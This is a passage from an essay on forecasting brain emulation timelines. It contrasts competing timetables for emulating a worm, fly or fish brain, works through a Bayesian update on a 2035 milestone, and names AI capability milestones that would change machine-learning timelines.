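| A larger brain simulation runs with guessed wiring | Almost no change | No change |

The small-animal result would be especially informative because the forecasters disagree sharply about it. Schons expects an emulation of a fly or fish, with over 300 times as many neurons as the worm, by 2034. The neuroscientists gave only a 10% chance of a worm emulation by 2035. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* partly supports Schons, arguing that researchers now have the tools to simulate a worm, but it calls a human brain "a long way off".

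Suppose someone thinks the two timetables are equally likely to be right. They think a convincing small-animal emulation by 2035 has an 80% chance if Schons's timetable is right and a 10% chance if the neuroscientists' is. If the emulation is achieved by then, their confidence in Schons's timetable should rise from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If it isn't, their confidence should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

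Predicting activity from structure matters even more for larger brains. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the wiring maps researchers can make and their ability to record activity across the same tissue. Another large map would make scanning look easier but wouldn't narrow that gap, so it should change a forecast only slightly. A method of predicting activity from structure that worked on zebrafish and then on mice would remove the main reason to doubt Schons's later dates.

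Sarma and colleagues suggest that long timelines for the machine learning route would need revising if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automated more than half of AI research. Either would be stronger evidence than another high score on a short test, and a model that showed continual learning over several months would be stronger evidence still.
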